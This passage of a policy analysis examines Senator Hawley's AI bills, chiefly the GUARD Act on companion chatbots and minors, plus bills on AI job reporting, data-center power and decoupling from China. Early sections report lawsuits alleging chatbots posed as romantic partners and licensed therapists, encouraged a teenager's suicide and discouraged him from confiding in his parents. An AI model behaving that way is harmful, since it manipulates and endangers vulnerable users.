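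Megan Garcia, whose suit against the same company later settled, said a chatbot had posed to her son as a romantic partner and a licensed psychotherapist. Matthew Raine spoke about his son Adam, who died by suicide in April 2025 at 16. Raine said ChatGPT had gone from homework helper to confidant to "suicide coach," and the family's lawsuit alleges that it discouraged Adam from confiding in his parents. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November, saying that Adam had violated its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

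The parents testified under oath, but a hearing does not test claims about the cause of a death the way a trial does. The companies responded publicly mainly by changing their products. OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI had already announced parental controls and other protections for teenagers when the Federal Trade Commission opened its own inquiry on September 11, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025). On the day of the hearing, OpenAI said it would estimate users' ages and treat users as minors when it was unsure. In October, Character.AI said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18.

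Two days after the hearing, Hawley demanded that OpenAI, Meta, Google, Character.AI and Snap hand over their communications about chatbot policies by October 17, his office said in *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). His letter to Sam Altman asked for documents on the risks ChatGPT poses to children and teenagers. OpenAI did not immediately comment, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony* (2025).

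### The GUARD Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill on October 28, 2025, with four cosponsors. On April 30, 2026, the Judiciary Committee approved a rewritten version proposed by Hawley. The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) contains both texts, which differ substantially.

Both texts define a chatbot as a service that accepts open-ended input and generates responses that its maker has not fully written in advance. A system that can discuss only a narrow subject, such as an airline's booking assistant, is exempt. An AI companion is a special kind of chatbot. In the original bill, it was any chatbot with human-like responses "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. The approved text requires that the chatbot simulate "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" and do one of the following:

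- persistently express affection for the user, or engage in interactions that involve the user's emotional disclosures; or
- keep up a persistent persona and present itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

The law would take effect 180 days after enactment. On that day a company would have to freeze every companion account and reopen each one only after verifying that its owner is an adult. A minor could not use a companion even with a parent's permission. The company could accept a government ID, or age information from a bank, an app store or a phone's operating system if it derives from a verified ID, but not a typed-in birth date. It would have to repeat the check periodically. It could not sell or share the data, keep it longer than necessary, or hire a verification firm from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

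Both versions forbid chatbots to claim to be human or to be licensed professionals. They also require every chatbot to tell users, adults included, that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. Elsewhere the committee changed a good deal:

| | Introduced, October 2025 | Approved, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and age checks | Every chatbot | AI companions only |
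| Notice that the chatbot is AI | At the start of a conversation and every 30 minutes | At the start of a conversation |
| Crime concerning sexual content | Offering a chatbot that "poses a risk" of soliciting minors | Offering a chatbot that engages minors in sexual conduct or gives them erotic material |
| Crime concerning self-harm and violence | Offering a chatbot that encourages them, whatever the user's age | Offering a chatbot that solicits, induces or coerces minors |
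| Maximum fine | $100,000 | $250,000 |

The changes to the crimes were necessary because almost any capable model "poses a risk" of producing sexual content for a minor who works hard enough to get it. A prosecutor could have used the original wording against nearly every developer. Under either version, the prosecutor would have to show that the company knew what its chatbot did or recklessly disregarded it. The offenses would go into the federal criminal code, but the only punishment would be a fine.

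The U.S. attorney general could also seek civil penalties of up to $250,000 for each violation of the rules on age checks, disclosures and minors' access. The bill has no rule for counting violations, but if a court counted each child as one, a company that let 400 children use a companion could owe $100 million. State attorneys general could get court orders but no money, and parents could not sue under the bill. That omission is strange, because Hawley asked in 2023 why Congress didn't just let people sue. Families would have to rely on state law, or on the AI LEAD Act if Congress passes it.

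### A 15-year-old opens a ChatGPT account

Under the original bill, OpenAI would have had to verify a 15-year-old's age before she could ask ChatGPT for help with algebra. She could then have used ChatGPT unless it counted as a companion.

Under the approved version, OpenAI would need to check a user's age only if ChatGPT is a companion, and explaining quadratic equations does not make it one. At the start of each conversation, the user would see notices that they were talking to an AI system and that it was no substitute for a doctor or a lawyer. The criminal provisions would still apply, so if OpenAI offered erotic conversation to adults, it would have good reason to find out which users are minors.

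Now suppose she writes at midnight about a breakup, and ChatGPT consoles her, remembers the conversation and asks the next day how she is feeling. That interaction involves "emotional disclosures from the user," and a court could find that it simulates an emotional relationship. Because the definition covers ChatGPT as a whole rather than single conversations, OpenAI would then have to freeze every account, verify which users are adults and bar the girl from using the chatbot even for algebra.

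OpenAI could reply that an assistant does not simulate a relationship just by answering a sad message kindly. The committee probably agrees, since it dropped the age checks for ordinary chatbots. But its new definition also dropped the word "designed," which weakens OpenAI's position, because a company has much less control over what people confide than over what it builds. Congress should restore that word. It should also say whether a company can put companion features in a separate mode for adults and leave the rest of the product open to teenagers.

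### How teenagers use chatbots

Hawley has said that more than 70 percent of American children use these products. The figure resembles one from a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in the spring of 2025, in which 72 percent had tried an AI companion at least once and about half used one at least a few times a month. When the bill was introduced, Senator Murphy, a cosponsor, said that nearly 70 percent of teenagers were turning to chatbots "as a substitute for friendship" (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). The survey does not support his claim, since only a third of the teenagers had used companions for social interaction or relationships of any kind, and most users still spent more time with real friends.

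Far fewer teenagers use dedicated companion apps than general assistants. When the Pew Research Center surveyed American teenagers in the fall of 2025, 59 percent used ChatGPT and 9 percent used Character.AI. Pew reported in February 2026 that about half had used chatbots for schoolwork and 12 percent for emotional support or advice. That 12 percent amounts to more than two million teenagers, many of whom presumably confide in general assistants that the GUARD Act may not cover.

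Much less is known about the effects. Testers from Common Sense Media and Stanford who posed as teenagers in 2025 easily got sexual content and dangerous advice from popular companion chatbots, but the tests didn't measure how often this happens to real children. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week randomized trial with 981 adults and found that the people who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial included no minors. This evidence is a good reason for rules about what chatbots may say to children. A ban on all companions for everyone under 18 rests more on caution than on this evidence. Caution is a reasonable basis when a child could die, but the sponsors should not present the science as settled.

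In Hawley's latest inquiry, he and Blumenthal sent Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, nine questions on October 21, 2026, about the company's AI tools in schools, its research into possible harms and its safeguards for students and teachers. They asked for answers by November 2. *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools* (Keith, 2026) reports that the senators fear children will come to depend on AI for schoolwork and emotional support. *Josh Hawley continues push against AI companies' inroads into schools* (St. Louis Post-Dispatch, 2026) reports that they also want Google to explain its marketing to children in classrooms. The GUARD Act would do little to address these concerns, because a homework tool that doesn't simulate friendship is not a companion.

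### Objections and replies

To keep children out, a company has to check every adult's age, and many adults tell companion chatbots things they would not want linked to their names. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, told Roll Call that the bill would force AI companies to store sensitive data in "honeypots ripe for cybercriminals." In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users, some of whom had submitted them to prove their age. The bill's limits on keeping and sharing data would partly reduce this risk. An app store can confirm that someone is an adult without the chatbot company ever seeing an ID, which would be a better safeguard, but the bill permits this method without requiring it.

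The constitutional objection is harder to answer. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from a think tank that generally favors light regulation of technology, argues that the bill restricts a wide range of speech because of its content and is unlikely to survive in court. Courts usually uphold such a law only if it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, and a companion that plays a fictional character is arguably more like a game than a drug. But in 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify ages. The GUARD Act's provisions on sexual material therefore have a fair chance of surviving, better than that of its ban on companions. Hawley's rewrite added a clause that would keep the rest of the law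 in force if a court struck down part of it.

ITIF also complains that the bill leaves no room for parental consent, which strengthens the constitutional argument because a judge could ask why Congress banned companions outright instead of letting parents decide. Doe's testimony is the best reply. She had set screen-time limits and parental controls, and her son had no social media, but she still did not know what the chatbots were telling him. Republican Senator James Lankford of Oklahoma made the same point more generally in *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, saying parents should not have to wonder whether a tool in their home is manipulating their children. This is a good argument against relying on parental controls alone, but it is less persuasive against requiring a parent's informed consent together with strict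 limits on what the chatbot may say.

A ban would also take away something that some teenagers find useful. In a national survey published in *JAMA Network Open* in November 2025, 13 percent of people aged 12 to 21 had sought mental health advice from generative AI, and 93 percent of those found it helpful. People can feel helped by bad advice, so the second figure is weak evidence that the advice was good. But a lonely 17-year-old who loses a chatbot companion may not find a therapist. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, another ITIF report, Ambrose (2026) prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Hawley says Congress has a moral duty to draw "bright-line rules." A clear rule is easier to enforce than a duty to be careful, if companies can tell which products it covers.

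### Rival bills in Congress and the states

Most of the competing bills would let minors keep using chatbots but change how the chatbots treat them. The closest rival is the CHATBOT Act, from Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat. As introduced, it set limits for children under 13 rather than 18 and required no age verification, according to The Daily Signal. Companies would have to offer family accounts through which parents could read chat logs and set time limits. The version the Senate Commerce Committee approved on August 5, 2026, requires parental consent before a minor opens an account. According to Cruz, companies would also apply their strongest safety settings to minors by default, refer suicidal children to crisis services and alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's (Liu 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*).

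A 16-year-old who is afraid of a parent may stop asking for help if that parent can read their chat logs. Still, the CHATBOT Act has a better scope than Hawley's bill because it would cover the general assistants that most teenagers use.

Two other bipartisan bills have similar aims. The SAFE KIDS Act, introduced in June by Republican John Curtis of Utah and Democrat Adam Schiff, would create a federal framework for safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). In July, Democrat Andy Kim of New Jersey and Republican Jon Husted of Ohio proposed a bill that would require parental safeguards and bar chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic exchanges with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).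 Curtis and Kim have since helped shape the CHATBOT Act. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* lists Curtis as a coauthor of the approved text and records two amendments from Kim.

The House passed a broader package, the KIDS Act, by 267 to 117 on June 29, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Its mild chatbot provisions would bar chatbots that talk with minors from posing as licensed professionals and require them to remind users that they are not human, encourage breaks and provide suicide prevention resources, according to Congresswoman Schrier's office. The package would also preempt some state law. Critics say this would make it harder to sue social media companies over the design of their products, and Blumenthal told reporters that preemption "should not be a part of it, period," according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash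 over kids' online safety* (2026). The GUARD Act, by contrast, leaves in place any state law that protects users at least as well as the act does.

States have moved faster than Congress. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users and to remind known minors every three hours to take a break, and it lets injured people sue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill in October 2025 because he feared it would amount to a ban on minors' use of chatbots. The GUARD Act's definition raises the same concern. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills by August 2026 and warned of a confusing patchwork. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, found that technology companies, besides resisting such bills, were trying to shape their wording so that some of the companies' main products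 would be exempt.

### Waiting for a vote

The GUARD Act has been on the Senate calendar since May 11, 2026, but the Senate had not voted on it by mid-November. The committee voted 22–0 for the bill despite what Hawley called a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry." Fox News reported that he then demanded that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, bring it to the floor immediately and threatened to force the issue.

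The Judiciary Committee's vote was unanimous and included Cruz, the sponsor of the main rival bill, so opposition there cannot explain the delay. Competition for floor time is a likelier cause, since the Commerce Committee has its own package and its chairman wants it passed. The House is another obstacle. When it passed the KIDS Act, *Kids' safety package wins House approval* (2026), a news report republished by Congressman Lieu's office, described the two chambers as deadlocked over which child safety bills to support. Thune would have had to use scarce floor time on a bill that the technology industry opposes and the House might ignore.

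If the bill lapses in January, it should be easier to revive than Hawley's other AI bills. Thirteen of its 20 sponsors are Democrats, whose party will then control the Senate floor.

In November 2026 Hawley and Durbin introduced a bill that would let families sue technology companies even if they had accepted terms of service that require arbitration, according to CBS News' *Hawley, Durbin introduce new bill ahead of first-ever congressional hearing on Roblox*. The bill returns to one of Doe's complaints and would give parents part of what the GUARD Act leaves out.

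## Jobs, data centers, China and the split in the Republican Party

Hawley's liability and chatbot bills address harm to individuals. He has also sponsored bills on AI's wider effects on towns and industries, such as lost jobs and higher electricity costs, and one that would end nearly all AI dealings with China. These bills have put him at odds with Republican leaders who want the United States to build AI as fast as possible.

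### Counting the jobs that AI replaces

Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on November 5, 2025. The bill would not stop an employer from replacing workers with AI. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, every publicly traded company and federal agency would have to tell the Bureau of Labor Statistics how many people in the United States it had:

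- laid off because AI replaced or automated their work;
- hired because it had adopted AI;
- decided not to replace, because AI could do the work of a position that someone held in the previous quarter; and
- begun to retrain because of AI.

A worker or position counts only if the change was "substantially due to" AI, a phrase the bill does not define. The Labor Department would have 180 days to decide which private companies must also report. The bureau would publish a summary and the underlying data within 60 days of the end of each quarter, and twice a year it would analyze the net effect on employment.

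Suppose an insurer installs an AI system that reads claims, loses a tenth of its customers in the same quarter, and lays off 300 clerks. Its managers could honestly report 300 AI layoffs, none, or any number between. They also have reasons to overstate the number, because investors may reward a company that credits AI, and to understate it, because senators may summon its chief executive. The bill provides for no audits or penalties. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a crime, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a debatable judgment was a lie.

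Even so, the current evidence does not include employers' reasons for their staffing decisions. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. It is hard to separate the effects of AI from other causes by comparing occupations, because a slowdown, for example, may hit junior staff first.

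The data collected under Hawley and Warner's bill, as written, would not settle that disagreement. Employers would report their industry but not the ages or occupations of the workers affected, so nobody could use the figures to check the Stanford result. A company that decides not to create 50 new junior jobs would report nothing, since nobody held those jobs. The Labor Department should ask for ages and occupations under a clause that lets it demand further information.

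In a 2025 release from Senator Warner's office, Hawley said experts project that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had made a similar prediction that May, but there is no consensus among economists that this will happen. The bill's data collection is a reasonable response to such an uncertain forecast, and much milder than the ban on driverless trucks Hawley had proposed two months earlier. The bill went to the Senate's labor committee, and Steven Horsford, a Nevada Democrat, drafted a House version the following April (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

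### Making data centers supply their own power

Hundreds of Festus residents packed a high school gymnasium and spent hours asking how a proposed $6 billion data center would affect their energy bills, land values and water. The council pointed to the developer's promises and later approved the project, and voters then punished the council for it. Hawley concluded from this in his June essay that the companies should face "binding legal requirements, not hollow promises."

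He and Blumenthal had already introduced such requirements in February 2026. Axios' *Hawley circulating data center costs bill* (2026) described their proposal as an attempt to write into law President Trump's pledge the month before that data centers would not raise household electricity bills. The U.S. Senate's *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act* (2026), or GRID Act, goes much further than that pledge. It covers private data centers that need at least 20 megawatts. Starting 180 days after enactment, nobody could build or run one unless all its electricity, including backup power, came from sources separate from the public grid.

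Data centers already in operation would have ten years to disconnect. Until then, each would need a yearly certificate from the energy secretary stating that it does not raise other customers' rates. The secretary would study, among other things, who paid for the data center's connection and how much it adds to peak demand. An owner whose data center did raise rates could still get the certificate by paying credits that cancel the effect. Companies would also have to publish their utility use, land purchases and any subsidies from local governments.

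A data center still under construction when the ban began would count as new, so the Festus project might need its own power plant before it could open. The minimum fine for a violation is $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. A year of fines would ruin the owner of a 20-megawatt site but would equal only about 6 percent of the Festus project's cost. A fine that rose with a site's power use would deter large companies better.

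Moving data centers off the grid would not completely protect households from higher energy bills. A data center with its own gas turbines buys fuel in the same market as the local utility and can push up the price of gas, which the utility passes on to its customers. The bill requires no certificate from new off-grid sites, so nobody would measure that effect.

In September 2026 Hawley introduced the No Tax Breaks for Data Centers Act. According to *Big Tech*, a page from his office, the bill would exclude data centers from Opportunity Zones, a 2017 program that rewards investment in low-income areas. An investor who holds an Opportunity Zone investment for ten years generally owes no capital gains tax on its growth. If a $100 million stake in a data center grew to $160 million, the exemption would save the investor $12 million at a 20 percent rate. Hawley has a good case for the exclusion,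 because few data centers bring a poor town many permanent jobs.

Senators in both parties have made similar proposals. Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, argued in a 2026 white paper that companies would build data centers without any such incentive, and proposed the same exclusion. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wants a federal tax equal to the full value of any state or local tax break for a data center (Staver 2026, *Ohio Senator Wants to Wipe Out Data Center Tax Breaks Nationwide*).

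### The moratorium and the permitting law

A week after the November election, Hawley listed a moratorium on data centers among the things Senate Republicans should do before losing their majority. He was the first Republican senator to call for one, according to *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium* (Merino, 2026). His spokesperson said it would last until Congress guaranteed that data centers would not raise people's rates. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, had proposed a pause in March, but theirs would last while Congress wrote rules for AI itself.

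The economist Matt Hasan agreed with Hawley about the problem but called a national moratorium "a blunt and economically costly response." In Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), Hasan recommended charging developers for the extra power generation and transmission their projects require.

A simple example supports Hasan's argument. Suppose a utility has $100 million a year in fixed costs and sells 1 million megawatt-hours, so it charges $100 per megawatt-hour to cover them. A data center then buys another 500,000 megawatt-hours. If serving it requires $80 million a year in upgrades and all customers share the cost, the charge rises to $120. If the upgrades cost only $20 million, the charge falls to $80, because the data center helps pay for the existing grid. Charging the data center for its own upgrades protects households in both cases. The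 GRID Act and a moratorium would spare households the increase in the first case but deny them the decrease in the second.

Congress adopted something close to Hasan's remedy within weeks. The nearly 500-page Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act speeds up permits for energy projects and directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. The office of Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat who cowrote the bill, estimated that data centers would contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, $35 billion more than under existing policy. The Senate passed the bill 62–33 on November 19. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Hawley and Mike Rounds of South Dakota were the only Republicans to vote no. Trump signed the bill on December 3 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R.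 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026).

Hawley said he opposed the bill because it threatened farmers' land and because the Senate had refused to vote on his amendments to protect landowners, according to Bommarito Consulting's *BAAJA Passes the Senate, 62–33* (2026). This is consistent with his long fight, on behalf of Missouri farmers, against the Grain Belt Express, a power line planned across their land. Grain Belt Express (2025) replied that he was depriving Americans of cheaper power as demand grew quickly. Both sides have a point, but Hawley ended up voting against the first federal law to make data centers pay for the grid, which was the main thing he had asked of them.

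### Cutting AI ties with China

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that rivaled leading American ones, and American technology stocks fell sharply. Hawley responded on January 29 by introducing the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (S.321). In his office's release, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, he said that American economic superiority required "cutting China off from American ingenuity."

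The bill has three main parts. The first would ban importing AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, and exporting American AI technology to China, starting 180 days after enactment. Willful violators would face the penalties in export control law, which include up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The second would forbid Americans to do AI research in China or with any Chinese university, laboratory or company, or to send them research information. An individual could be fined $1 million and an organization $100 million. Violators would also lose their federal grants and contracts and could receive no federal grants or loans for five years. The third would bar Americans from knowingly investing in or lending to a Chinese company that works on AI and supports China's military or surveillance, or is implicated in human rights abuses.

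Hawley's definition of AI covers any software that uses computation to "make or aid decisions," which includes spreadsheets. Read literally, the import ban could apply to accounting programs. Its list of covered technology also includes memory chips and hard drives made for AI.

Anyone can copy the weights of an open-weight model. If a graduate student in St. Louis downloads a Chinese one from a server in Beijing after the ban begins, she has probably imported it. She could in principle go to prison if she knew this was illegal, and could still owe a civil penalty if she didn't. It is less clear whether downloading a copy already on an American server counts as importing, because the bill does not define importation and the model crossed the border before she touched it. She could keep using a copy she had downloaded before the ban, since the bill restricts importing a model rather than possessing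 or running one.

Her professor and a laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing coauthor a paper on detecting deceptive AI. This clearly violates the bill, even if the findings are public and useful to everyone. He could owe $1 million and would lose federal research money for at least five years. If he were a permanent resident rather than a citizen, a conviction could also get him deported, because the bill adds the offense to immigration law's list of aggravated felonies. Even downloading a paper directly from the laboratory's website might count as an illegal transfer of research information.

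Researchers object that S.321 would cut Americans off from work they need to follow. Chinese laboratories publish many of the best open-weight models, and American scientists need to download them to test them for hidden flaws or learn from their methods. The bill's export ban would also hurt American open models, because anyone who posts a model's weights online makes them available in China, and the bill lacks the exception that export rules have long made for published work. Hawley's strongest answer is that open research also helps the Chinese military. That justifies limits on work with military laboratories, or on advanced chips, but not a ban on nearly all scientific contact.

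Hawley pursued the military argument at a hearing of his crime subcommittee on April 9, 2025. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, testified that the company had briefed Chinese officials on AI and other technologies while it was trying to enter the Chinese market. She linked those briefings to reports that Chinese military researchers had used Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Meta called her testimony false and said it does not operate its services in China. The researchers could have downloaded Llama without any briefing, so the hearing supported restrictions on open models more than it supported her account of how China had benefited.

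Trump has since moved chip policy in the other direction. His administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 but allowed them again that summer. In December he said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the U.S. government got a quarter of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case. S.321 would forbid all of these sales. The bill has no cosponsors, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) records no action after its referral to the Judiciary Committee.

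### The race with China and the fight over state laws

Trump, Ted Cruz and House Speaker Mike Johnson argue that heavy regulation would let China take the lead in AI. Their case is strongest against conflicting state laws. A company that must comply with 50 states' laws may spend its money on lawyers instead of research, while a Chinese rival answers to one government. Cruz often credits American dominance online to the light regulation of the early internet. Johnson has called the prospect of 50 sets of state rules a national security concern.

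In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked enforcement of state and local AI laws for ten years. According to the Center for American Progress Action, a liberal advocacy group, the ban would have covered laws that let local governments restrict or tax AI data centers. Hawley opposed the ban, saying states should be free to try different approaches. The Senate removed it from the bill on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1. Republican leaders failed to revive it in a defense bill that autumn, so Trump signed an executive order in December directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself, so the companies still want a statute.

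Hawley answers that the country should not win the AI race by giving up what makes winning worthwhile. In June he wrote that Americans who want to lead the world in technology and keep their values should listen to the people of Festus. This is a sound reply to anyone who treats speed as the only goal. But it does not show that his own rules would slow the country only a little, which would require evidence about each one.

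The White House has responded to public worry about AI with voluntary commitments from companies. On September 29, 2026, the day before Hawley's hearing on rogue agents, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The White House said in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported. The accord produced promises of audits within weeks, which none of Hawley's bills has done. But a company can abandon a voluntary commitment, and people harmed by its AI cannot sue over the broken promise.

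### Allies, critics and an inconsistency

Most of Hawley's cosponsors are Democrats, but Republicans are less united against him than their leaders' speeches suggest. Roger Marshall of Kansas said in July that he would "certainly support" local moratoriums on data centers. Jon Husted of Ohio sponsored a bill to make technology companies pay for the power and infrastructure their data centers use. Neither has gone as far as Hawley. Hasan told Newsweek that senators who want companies to be accountable are not necessarily ready to halt construction.

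Free-market conservatives object to the agenda as a whole. Dean Ball complained that the testing bill would give the government a veto over AI. His complaint fits the GRID Act better, because an energy secretary could close a working data center by refusing its yearly certificate. Free-market conservatives also argue that for two centuries new machines have destroyed particular jobs while raising wages overall. Hawley concedes in his essay that automation may create new work, but replies that the people who lose their jobs are often not the ones who get the new jobs. This is true, and it is a better argument for helping those people than for slowing automation.

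The most serious tension is between Hawley's goals of slowing data centers and beating China, because training and running advanced models takes enormous computing power. In an invented example, the United States has 100 units of AI computing and adds 50 a year, while China has 10 and adds 10. Without a moratorium, the American lead would be 7.5 to 1 after one year and 6.25 to 1 after three. With a moratorium, it would be 5 to 1 after one year and 2.5 to 1 after three. The country would still be well ahead after a short pause but would waste much of its advantage in a long one.

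The two aims are compatible if the pause is brief and the United States keeps advanced chips from China, which would hold down the Chinese figure. They are harder to reconcile under Hawley's moratorium, which has no end date. It would last until Congress passed a guarantee on rates, and Congress is slow, as he has often complained. Companies might also build in the Persian Gulf instead, where Washington would have less control over the chips. Making data centers pay their own costs conflicts much less with his China policy, since a company that pays can keep building. Trump similarly presented the permitting law as a way to compete with China, according to One News Page's *Trump signs energy and infrastructure permitting reform bill at Interior Department* (2026).

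### After the November election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, and data centers were one of the issues. Voters in ten states faced 41 ballot measures on them (Edwards, 2026, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*). A Newsweek analysis found that the lawmakers who had most strongly backed faster construction were the most likely to lose. Hawley had warned of this backlash, telling E&E News that if politicians ignored voters' demand for protection from higher energy costs, voters would make sure they got the message, and that "it'll probably be unpleasant."

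The result nevertheless reduces his power, because he will lose his two subcommittee chairs. He can still question witnesses and write letters, but Democrats will choose the subjects of the hearings. His pending bills, including the GUARD Act, will have to start again in January.

Some of the bills may do better under Democrats. Blumenthal, who cosponsored the GRID Act, will be in the majority, and a Democratic leader has less reason than John Thune to protect Trump's policy of rapid construction. Hawley would also be useful to Democrats, who will need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. Trump can still veto whatever passes, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. The permitting law is also a new obstacle to the GRID Act, since senators who voted for that law can say they have already made data centers pay.
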